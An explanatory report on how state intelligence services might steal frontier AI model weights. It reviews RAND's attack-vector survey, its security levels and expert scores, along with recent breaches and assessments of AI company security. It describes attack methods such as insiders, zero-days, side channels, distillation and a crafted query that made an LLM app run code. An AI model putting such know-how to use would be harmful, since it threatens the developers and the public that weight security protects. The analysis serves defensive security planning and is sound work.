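# State attacks on AI model weights: the methods, and why experts disagree about the most advanced ones

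## Model weights, state attackers and the survey that framed the debate

An artificial intelligence model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer.

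The most advanced AI models at any given time are called frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of theirs secret. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on guarded servers. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that outsiders used its most capable models through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending queries, and that only its partner Microsoft also held unreleased weights.

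A state that wants such a model can try to steal the weights, using means that criminals lack, such as stocks of unpublished software flaws and agents placed among a company's staff. Security specialists mostly agree about what criminals can do to an AI company, but they disagree about what the strongest states can do and whether any defence would stop them.

### What a thief gets

Model weights are worth stealing because a frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of 2023. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that rate, $78 million would pay for roughly twelve trillion words of GPT-4's output.

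A thief who has the weights needs little besides computing power to use them. Nevo and colleagues list only one other requirement, the architecture, which determines how the weights fit together. A thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author, adds some knowledge of machine learning to the list and calls all of this "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights oneself.

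The developer also loses its safeguards when the weights are stolen. A company can monitor the queries that come through its API and cut off a customer who seems to be planning an attack, but it can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo that with fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. The company can't recall the stolen copy either. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cite a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

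Stolen weights become outdated, usually within months, as better models are developed, but how much this matters depends on what the thief wants. In an economic race between countries, an old model loses value, though Nevo thinks a theft could still save the thief years. For someone who wants to do harm with the model, it stays just as useful after a better one appears elsewhere.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

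The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and Nevo and colleagues expected them to grow. A file that large takes time to move, and moving it leaves traces that a defender can look for. Hardly anyone has a good reason to copy the whole file. Researchers and customers need the model's output, so a company can give them access through a narrow software interface that returns answers but provides no way to copy the weights. The architecture is much harder to keep secret, because an engineer can remember it and many engineers need to know it. Much of the training data comes from public sources.

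RAND, the non-profit US research organisation that published the 2024 survey, later tried to apply the same approach to ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that the techniques and know-how that make models better are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Participants in their workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call. Ideas are also harder to control than weights because a company can hardly stop its researchers from remembering them, whereas it can forbid anyone to keep weights on a laptop.

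Model weights are not necessarily more valuable to steal than training methods. Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a method can improve every model the thief later trains, which makes some ideas more valuable in certain respects than any single model. A rich state with its own AI industry might reasonably try to steal both.

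Weights are also harder to isolate than most state secrets, because a company that sells access to a model has to keep it available online.

### How RAND built its list

The survey by Nevo and colleagues appeared in May 2024 and supplied most of the vocabulary now used in this debate. It covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of large language models and similar systems. It leaves out sabotage of a model, misuse by ordinary customers, and models whose weights the developer has already published. Nevo and colleagues also mostly assumed that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company attacked by its own government has a harder problem than any they describe.

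They interviewed 32 people:

- six government national security staff who specialise in information security
- six prominent figures from the information security industry
- eight senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- six other senior staff at those companies
- four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations
- two specialists in insider threats

From these interviews and published sources, they listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They usually included a vector because there was evidence that someone had already used it successfully against a real system. They included newer methods, several of them aimed at AI systems, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was young but likely to work. They also included a small number of advanced state methods because several experts said real cases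 existed, though there was no public evidence of them.

That last rule is reasonable, because a list of only published cases would miss whatever intelligence services have hidden. But it also means that readers cannot check some of the entries that matter most for states. Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked at AI companies and only six for governments, so probably few of them could speak about secret state operations from current experience.

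The survey sorts the attack vectors into nine categories. Most of its evidence, including most of the cases below, comes from thefts and break-ins that did not involve AI.

| Category (number of vectors) | What the attacker does | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Makes a machine carry out the attacker's commands | The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries |
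| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Uses a real user's password or key | Hackers reached Dropbox user data in 2012 with a password that an employee had reused and LinkedIn had leaked |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Breaks the mechanism that decides who gets in | Intruders at DigiNotar, a firm that vouched for the identity of websites, produced false certificates in 2011 and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
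| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finds a copy or an entrance that the defenders overlooked | A thief took a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Goes through the AI software or the model's own answers | With a crafted question, an attacker made MathGPT, an application built on GPT-3, run code that gave access to its private settings |
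| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Listens in, reads leaked signals or reaches an isolated network | A flaw in a Zoom feature, reported in 2023, exposed users to eavesdropping |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Gets to the machine in person | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Comes in through a supplier | Thieves entered the network of the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
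| Human intelligence (5) | Recruits, pressures or plants people | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade |

The AI-specific category was the least documented in 2024, but the record has since grown. The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI now say that AI companies based in China use distillation against US frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers to imitate its behavior, without taking the original weights.

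### Five classes of attack, five levels of defence

"A state" is too loose a description of an attacker, because the same intelligence service may spend a few weeks of routine effort on one target and several years on another. Nevo and colleagues therefore classify operations by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, at which a system can withstand operations of that class.

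| Class | People | Time | Budget | Matching level of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
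| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | About 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by such powers |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest powers | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: might plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

The step from OC4 to OC5 matters most for the dispute. An OC4 operation brings together hackers, spies and people trained for physical entry, and can draw on state privileges such as legal cover and intercepted communications. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 of these a year. This is consistent with leaked US documents they cite, which show that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. OC4 operations are routine enough that a developer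 of frontier models has to expect them.

An OC5 operation has ten times as many people and a hundred times the money. Even a superpower can afford only a handful. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a single operation at the OC5 ceiling would cost more than a quarter of that, though spread over years. The budgets stated for these operations understate a state's resources because they exclude the infrastructure and access that its service has built up over decades.

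However, the bigger difference is that the people in an OC5 operation know things nobody has published, not that they have more money. A defender can prepare for a well-funded version of a known attack by spending more on the known remedy, but for a method no outsider has described, the defender has to guess how large a safety margin to build in. Experts disagree mostly about how large that margin should be.

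The definitions of the security levels reflect the same difficulty. The first four describe a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers, while SL5 describes one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. In 2024 the authors thought nobody could yet build an SL5 system. They offer the levels as benchmarks for planning, not as a formal standard.

People use them as a yardstick anyway. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence, but if they are right, the companies can hold off organised crime and cannot count on holding off even an ordinary state operation.

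### How single steps become a theft

Few of the 38 vectors would be enough on their own to steal the weights. Most are single steps, and an attacker combines several, often from different categories. Security specialists call the full sequence a kill chain.

A break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, shows the pattern, and no single step in it was remarkable. The attackers began with an employee's home computer, which ran an outdated media program with a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. They used that flaw to install software that recorded the employee's keystrokes, which gave them the password to sensitive company material.

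Against an AI company, the chain might start with an employee typing a password into a convincing fake login page. The attackers use that account to reach an administrator's, which gives them wider access. They find the weights encrypted, so they need a key, which they might get from one of the few people who hold emergency access. Finally, they have to move terabytes of data out of the company's network without being caught by whatever monitoring it has.

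The size of the weights protects only against the last step of a theft, copying them out. The encryption that Nevo and colleagues recommend from SL2 upwards uses keys of at least 256 bits. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, about one thirty-billionth of a terabyte, so an attack far too slow to copy the weights, such as one that picks up faint signals from a chip, may still be quick enough to steal the key. Nevo and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a high feasibility score, their 1 to 5 rating of how likely an operation is to carry out a given attack, does not mean that the whole theft is likely.

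A chain of steps gives the defender several chances to stop an attack, since a failure at any step can end or expose the operation. But the attacker can usually choose among several methods for each step. A company that has made its passwords almost impossible to steal gains little if a forgotten copy of the weights is stored unencrypted on a research server.

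## What the experts scored and where they split

Nevo and colleagues gave each of the 38 attack vectors five feasibility scores, one for each class of operation from OC1 to OC5. They based these 190 scores on the opinions of the people they interviewed. The scores are easy to misread because they depend on particular assumptions about the target and the attacker.

### What a score means

A score is a rough probability that one operation of a given class succeeds with a given method against one target. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20 to 40%, a 3 means 40 to 60%, a 4 means 60 to 80%, and a 5 means more than 80%.

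The target is an average technology company with security that anyone can buy, which corresponds to SL1. The company keeps sensitive data on internal systems, encrypts the weights as best it can and relies on the guards at its cloud provider's data centre. If OpenAI and Anthropic are near SL3, as the Financial Times's sources say, many of the scores are too high for them. Nobody has published equivalent scores for a better-defended company.

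The experts assumed a weak target except where a method exists to defeat a particular defence, in which case they had to assume that the target has that defence. They therefore scored breaking into protected hardware against a target that has such hardware, but scored social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) against an ordinary firm with ordinary staff. This makes it risky to compare rows of the table, because a 5 for social engineering and a 3 for breaking into hardware partly reflect how well the imagined victim had prepared for each.

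Success means only getting a step closer to the weights, so the odds of a complete theft are much lower. A software flaw that lets an intruder run code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count as a step. If a theft needs four steps in a row and each has a 70% chance of success, which would earn a 4, the chance of completing all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

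Finally, the score includes the attacker's willingness. Nevo and colleagues asked for the chance that three things are all true: the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker would go ahead despite the cost and risk if the theft required it. In an invented example, a 60% chance that the weakness exists, an 80% chance that the attacker can exploit it and a 50% chance that the attacker would go ahead multiply to 24%, a score of 2. If the attacker wanted the model enough to be certain to go ahead, the chance would double to 48%, a score of 3, with no change in technique.

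This probably explains the lowest scores in the table. Military takeover of a site gets a 1 for OC4 and a 2 for OC5. A major power's army could presumably seize an office building, so the doubt must be mostly about whether a state would start a war to do it. For other methods, it is much harder to tell how much a low score reflects doubt about a state's ability rather than its willingness.

Each score describes the most capable attacker in its class. This matters most for OC3, which groups crime syndicates with company insiders, whose skills are very different. The scores also describe attackers as of 2024, and Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as likely to change very fast: social engineering, password cracking and all five of the AI-specific attacks.

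### The scores

These are the scores for twelve of the 38 vectors, for the three strongest classes of operation.

| Attack vector | OC3: crime syndicates, insiders | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Deliberate backdoors in the access control system | 1 | 2 | 2 |
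| Tampering with services and equipment the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Side channels | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the company | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access control | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 38 vectors, two received the top score of 5 for OC3, nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5. So in the experts' combined view, a top-priority state operation (OC5) would very likely succeed with more than half of them, at least against an average company.

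The step from OC4 to OC5 usually adds one point or none, but it adds two for six vectors: reaching air-gapped networks, evading physical access control, armed break-in, placing a candidate, using leverage over the organisation, and gaining access that the organisation approves. If the scores are right, a state that gives a theft top priority gains most in what its people can do on the ground and in reaching machines with no outside connection, because its ordinary operations already score highly on most hacking.

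Nevo and colleagues also use the table to pick out the methods that only states can manage. Their rule is a score of 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, and a score above 1 for OC4 or OC5. They count eight such vectors, but nine rows of their table fit:

- deliberate backdoors
- model extraction
- side channels
- evading physical access control
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover
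- placing a candidate
- leverage over the organisation

The miscount probably comes from military takeover, the only one of the nine methods that still scores 1 at OC4. Without it, the count is eight. The survey's summary gives a third figure, "about a dozen", for methods feasible only for states. The stated rule gives nine. The error changes little, but companies are supposed to use this list to find threats they may have overlooked.

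### What an average hides

According to the methods chapter of RAND (2024), the experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores, and finally argued about them in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. That was a sensible use of their time, but it means some scores may rest on very few opinions, and the table doesn't show which ones.

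Some experts answered in ranges or in words, so the published figure is a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an exact average. The researchers also threw out any estimate that existing evidence directly contradicted. They give the example of an expert calling a method infeasible for a class of attacker that has already used it several times. This rule is reasonable, but it can raise scores more easily than lower them, because a single well-documented attack can refute "impossible" and it is hard to imagine a public record that would refute "likely".

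A bigger problem is that an average can't show disagreement. If four experts score a method 1, 1, 5 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all four had scored it 3. But when all four choose 3, they agree that the attack has roughly even odds. In the split group, two experts think it will almost certainly fail and two think it will almost certainly work, so some of them must be badly wrong.

The score of 3 for side channels at OC5 may well reflect a split among the experts, because Nevo and colleagues single out the topic as one on which opinions differed widely. They don't publish the individual answers. A 3 would be a fair summary if all the experts were guessing, but if half had seen such attacks work and the other half had only read that they were impractical, the truth would be closer to 5.

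Direct access to zero-days at scale drew the same kind of disagreement, yet its score for OC5 is 5, which would be hard to reach if many experts dissented. With ten experts, nine 5s and one 1 would average 4.6, which rounds to 5, but eight 5s and two 1s would average 4.2, which rounds to 4. So either very few experts doubted that the strongest states have this ability, or the researchers set some of the doubts aside. The disagreement was more likely about who else has it.

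### One attempt and many

Each score covers one attempt by one operation, and Nevo and colleagues warn that many attempts raise the total chance of success. If five independent attempts each have a 30% chance of success, which is a score of 2, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. A method that looks unpromising in the table can therefore be likely to succeed at least once for a state that runs more than a hundred standard operations a year.

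The 83% figure depends on the five attempts being independent. A 30% chance against an arbitrary company could mean that three companies in ten have the weakness. In that case, five attempts on the same company are barely better than one, because a company without the weakness will repel all five. Five attempts on five different companies would still give 83%. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders or teach the attackers something useful for the next one. The 83% figure is therefore more useful to a government worried about its whole AI industry than to a single company.

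### Where the experts agreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, which make up four of the nine categories (running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access control and going around the main security system) and 15 of the 38 vectors. The one clear exception is zero-days at scale. The experts also agreed much more about amateurs, professional criminals and crime syndicates than about states.

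Experts also generally agreed that company insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put serious effort into reducing it. An insider can help with many of the methods on the list, from revealing a password to plugging in a device, so the concern extends beyond traditional spying.

On the five AI-specific attacks, most experts agreed that they didn't know. Nevo and colleagues rightly distinguish this shared uncertainty from a dispute, in which at least some of the people may have the answer. A score of 2 or 3 here mostly reflects a lack of knowledge. The scores are also more than two years old, and the field has moved quickly since then.

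### Where they split

The experts disagreed most about physical access, supply chain attacks, human intelligence, and listening in on or reaching isolated systems. These categories hold 18 vectors, nearly half the list. They include all six vectors on which a top-priority state operation scores two points higher than a standard one, so the disagreement was widest over the methods that, by the experts' own average, distinguish the strongest attackers.

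Human intelligence is on this list even though everyone worries about insiders. Experts can agree that a disloyal employee would be dangerous and still disagree about how easily a foreign service could bribe an employee or get its own candidate hired.

Nevo and colleagues suggest that experts disagree about these methods because the methods lie outside digital security, academics seldom study them, or only a few attackers use them. Each of these reduces the public evidence, so an expert's view depends heavily on where that expert has worked. A specialist who has spent twenty years responding to criminal break-ins may never have seen a state operation that stayed hidden. Nevo and colleagues also found that some senior security specialists had never heard of certain offensive tools or presumed that the tools couldn't work.

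This doesn't settle who is right. Someone from an intelligence service may know of real cases, but may also overrate methods that the service is proud of. It is therefore better to resolve the disputed rows by weighing the evidence on each method than by counting the experts on each side.

### The public record of stolen weights

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. Neither the Meta leak of 2023 nor the Mistral leak of 2024 is a known case of a state breaking in. Townsend reports accusations against Chinese companies, but these concern distillation, not theft of the weights themselves.

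The nearest public case since then is two breaches at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts in early October 2026. The company later said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, says specifically that the intruders accessed incomplete model weights.

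In the second breach, attackers compromised an outside cloud provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). One affected customer, the software company Notion, had used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

None of this amounts to a state theft of a frontier model. Fireworks linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, and the intruders reached material belonging to its customers, not to a leading AI developer. Criminals who break into such companies often want to resell access to AI models at the victim's expense. Still, the case bears on the scores in two ways. First, the attackers got in with stolen credentials and through a supplier, two routes on which criminals already score well. Second,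 Fireworks' first notice, as 林 recounts, reported no sign that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. The company corrected this about a month later, after an investigation with an outside security firm. A company that didn't suspect it had been hacked could take far longer to discover that models were involved.

### How much silence proves

Many of the national security experts surveyed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo and colleagues add that most such attacks go on for years before anyone discovers them. They conclude that an estimate based only on detected operations will be too low, especially for the most advanced methods.

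Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that before looking at the public record you think it equally likely that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights and that none has. Suppose also that 90% of such thefts stay hidden. You then look and find no report of a theft. Silence was certain if there was no theft, and had a 90% chance if there was one. The revised probability of a theft is

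(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%.

Hearing of no thefts has lowered the estimate by only three percentage points. The size of the drop depends almost entirely on how often we would hear about a theft if one happened. If half of all thefts stayed hidden, the estimate would fall to 33%, and if only one in ten did, it would fall to 9%.

The absence of publicly known thefts is better evidence against frequent thefts than against rare ones. Suppose there were either no thefts or twenty, again with even odds, and each theft independently had a 90% chance of staying hidden. All twenty would stay hidden only about 12% of the time, so if none is publicly known, the probability that they happened falls to about 11%. The public record is therefore quite compatible with one or two hidden thefts but fits poorly with a long series, unless nearly every theft stays secret.

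The 90% is an assumption, because the experts said only "vast majority" and were talking about state attacks in general. Thefts of weights might come to light more often than other state attacks, since terabytes leaving a network are conspicuous and a state that used a stolen model widely might reveal the theft. But they might also come to light less often, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a company that discovers the theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

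The calculation also gives no reason to think that a theft has happened, since it lowers a starting estimate of 5% to about 4.5%. The secrecy argument is only a reason not to treat an empty record as good news, and it is a mistake to treat that record as a sign of the thieves' skill.

### The trouble with secret evidence

The obvious objection is that outsiders can't check any of this. If an official says a method works but the proof is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the target was well defended, whether the method worked once or routinely, or whether the account was exaggerated as people repeated it. Officials may also have reasons to make foreign intelligence services sound formidable, since budgets depend on how serious the threat seems. And if secrecy explains every absence of evidence, no observation could count against the claim.

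Another gap in the argument is that an operation can stay out of the public record without being technically advanced. A state could steal a password with a convincing email and never be caught. So the interviewees could be entirely right about how much stays secret while the sceptics are right that exotic methods are rare.

Some checks are possible, though, because state secrets do come out through leaks, court cases and researchers who find an operation years later. Nevo and colleagues point to many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. In those cases, outsiders can compare what sceptics believed at the time with what states were doing. A method with such a history deserves a higher estimate than one supported only by assurances.

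Another argument, which doesn't depend on secrets, is about cost. A state that keeps a stock of attack tools and uses each more than once pays much less for one additional attack than the full price of the tools. Analysts often judge an attack by that full price, for instance by saying that a way to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. Estimates made this way will make state attacks look rarer than they are. This seems right to me as far as money goes, but using a tool also risks exposing it, and that risk doesn't shrink.

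### How much defence is enough

Nevo and colleagues use the scores to decide which defences to recommend at each security level. They introduce a measure at the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for the attack that the measure counters. Side channels score 1 for OC3 and 2 for OC4, so protection against them starts at SL4, with shielding against the simplest forms, and becomes much more elaborate at SL5. Had the experts scored OC4 one point lower, a company aiming for SL4 could, under this rule, have built its data centre without paying for that shielding.

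Experts agreed less about defences as the attackers got stronger, much as they did about attacks. They largely accepted the recommendations for SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they argued over details, with some wanting slightly more and others slightly less. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what would work at all, and the most controversial measures were those that would slow research or make it harder for colleagues to work together.

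Experts disagreed strongly about limiting how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Experts disagreed just as strongly about capping how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered the cap an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly disturb legitimate use, while others considered it both ineffective and very disruptive.

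The experts overwhelmingly agreed that companies need modern, well-built basic security, without which the more advanced measures work poorly, and that confidential computing was the right next step. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip processes it, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use with frontier models.

More recent work hasn't resolved the disagreement about the most advanced attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights from the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, and Bengio and colleagues warn that data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. People with very different views about what a company should do could accept both statements.

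Some of the experts surveyed thought that the SL3 measures, which include two independent layers of security, would be enough against every attacker, including states. Others said that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. The security levels are based on a view between these two, that advanced attacks are real and a company can stop most of them if it is willing to take demanding measures. For SL5, those measures are eight independent layers of security, keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers, and probably help from the government's own security agencies.

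## The view that strong conventional security is enough

RAND did not give the names or reasons of the experts who considered the SL3 measures enough against every attacker, so readers have to judge their view from the measures themselves and from how states choose their methods.

A weaker version of this view is easier to find in print. People who hold it accept that exotic attacks exist, but they think a company should fix its ordinary weaknesses first. The company would still need to reach SL4 and SL5 later, whereas under the strong version it could stop spending at SL3.

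### Why SL3 might stop a state

"Conventional" is a slightly misleading word for SL3, which is far stricter than what most companies have. Under SL3, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed places, on machines used for nothing else. Staff can access them only through a narrow software interface, and more than one person must approve sensitive access. Guards sweep the premises for intruders and hidden devices. The company also plants decoys to catch intruders, and it pays an elite outside team to attack its systems with access to the design and code.

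RAND also designed SL3 assuming that the attacker already has something unexpected, such as a zero-day, an insider's access or better knowledge of the system than its developers have. So supporters of the strong version can accept that states have secret tools, as long as they believe a well-built system can survive them.

The security researcher Mark Dowd, whom RAND quotes, said in a talk on finding software flaws that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and finding a bug there is a detail. The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and probe. Shrinking it removes undiscovered flaws along with known ones, which is a reason to think strong conventional security is enough. But Dowd's remark doesn't show how small the surface must be to stop a state.

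Many exotic methods also need an ordinary step first. An attacker may have to get a device close to a chip to pick up its faint signals, and has to reach the system that guards the weights to use a secret flaw in it. Guards, sweeps and narrow interfaces hinder those first steps, whatever the attacker planned to do next. This is probably the best argument for the strong version. It is weakest for equipment that was tampered with before delivery, because the attacker took the first step at the supplier. SL3 calls for suppliers whose security matches the company's own, but a customer will struggle to check that.

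If a state operation has a 70% chance of getting through each of SL3's two independent layers, it gets through both 49% of the time. To bring that down to 10%, each layer has to stop the attacker about 68% of the time. Anyone who thinks SL3 is enough is therefore assuming that each layer stops the world's best attackers at least two times in three, and that no single method defeats both layers.

### The cheapest path

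Even the richest intelligence service has limited staff and a long list of targets, so it has good reason to use the easiest method that works. If a convincing email will get the password, there is no point in risking a rare tool. RAND notes that an attacker who exploits a flaw in widespread software risks losing the use of that flaw in other operations.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose a secret method always works and costs $1 million to use once more. Suppose it is also worth $30 million in future operations, and each use carries a 20% risk of exposing it. Its real cost is then

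$1 million + 0.2 × $30 million = $7 million.

Phishing uses fake messages to get passwords or access. If a phishing campaign costs $100,000 and works half the time, each success costs $200,000 on average. That is 35 times cheaper, so the service will try phishing first and may never need the secret method.

The argument shows why ordinary security is so valuable. In this example, a company that makes phishing useless raises the cost of a theft from $200,000 to $7 million, which is more than a crime syndicate with an OC3 budget of $1 million can spend. But the theft could still happen, because a standard state operation can spend up to $10 million, and $7 million is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

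The cheapest-path argument is therefore a good guide to which method a state will use, but a much worse guide to whether it will give up. SL3 is enough only if the cheapest method it leaves open costs more than the model is worth to the thief. That might be true of a model that will be out of date in six months, but it is harder to believe of one that could save a rival country years of work.

Rare methods may also be getting cheaper to use. In a working draft on AI and security policy, ekr (2026) finds that AI models are very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws. An intelligence service that can quickly replace an exposed flaw loses little by exposing it. If the future value in the example drops from $30 million to $5 million, the cost of using the method drops from $7 million to $2 million. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. ekr sees some progress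 there, but thinks attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. AI models don't make it much cheaper to tamper with a shipment of chips or to place an agent on the staff.

### What the record of breaches can show

Well-known breaches have often begun with ordinary methods. Operation Aurora, which took trade secrets from leading American companies including Google, started with targeted phishing. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into systems from 2015 to 2018 through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012, and had reportedly made $5.9 million by 2018. RAND also cites scanning data in which about 40% of websites had known security problems. The LastPass and Fireworks intruders didn't need advanced methods either. Security teams are right to conclude from this record that they should start with passwords and updates.

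The public record is weaker evidence about what states can do when they have to. Ordinary attacks may dominate it partly because they are easier to discover. If 80 ordinary and 20 exotic operations succeeded, and investigators found half of the ordinary ones but only one in twenty of the exotic ones, they would find 40 ordinary operations and one exotic one. The public record would then be about 98% ordinary, although the true figure is 80%.

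Most of the victims were also far below SL3, and attackers who find an easy way in have no reason to use more advanced methods, so attacks on better-defended victims are more informative. RAND lists Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company, among those that "strongly prioritize security". In the Triangulation attack, hackers exploited software flaws to put spyware on its employees' iPhones. If attackers take the easiest path that works, this is the kind of attack to expect against a hard target. It counts against the strong version of the view, though breaking into an employee's phone is still short of breaking into a server that holds model weights.

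In the latest case, the *New York Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. They reportedly used an AI-powered tool called Artex, which automates attacks and lets hackers move quickly from one organisation to the next. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not verify the report and did not say how the hackers first got in, which makes the case harder to interpret. If they used a new method, the case counts against relying on conventional security, but if they got in through software that nobody had updated, it supports dealing with ordinary weaknesses first, even at an intelligence agency.

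### Where the companies stand

The *Financial Times* published its report on OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Besides the two sources who placed the companies at or just below SL3, it quoted two former White House officials, whose comments Faisal relays. Brianna Rosen, who served on the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is itself well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match their statements about risk. She thinks they could do much more and should be required to. RAND thanks Neuberger among the experts it consulted for its survey, so she is not a fully independent judge of RAND's scale.

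Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, because outsiders can't easily see who has to approve access to the weights or how well the monitoring works, and they could err in either direction. Accounts of the assessments also differ slightly. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3, while *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter analysis, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. These accounts may share sources, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

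But Anthropic agrees with its critics on the most important point, that its protections aren't designed to stop the most advanced state attacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, summarises the risk report the company published that month. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of novel zero-days, and says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet defend against them. ASL numbers don't correspond to those on RAND's scale. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still miss SL3 for that reason alone.

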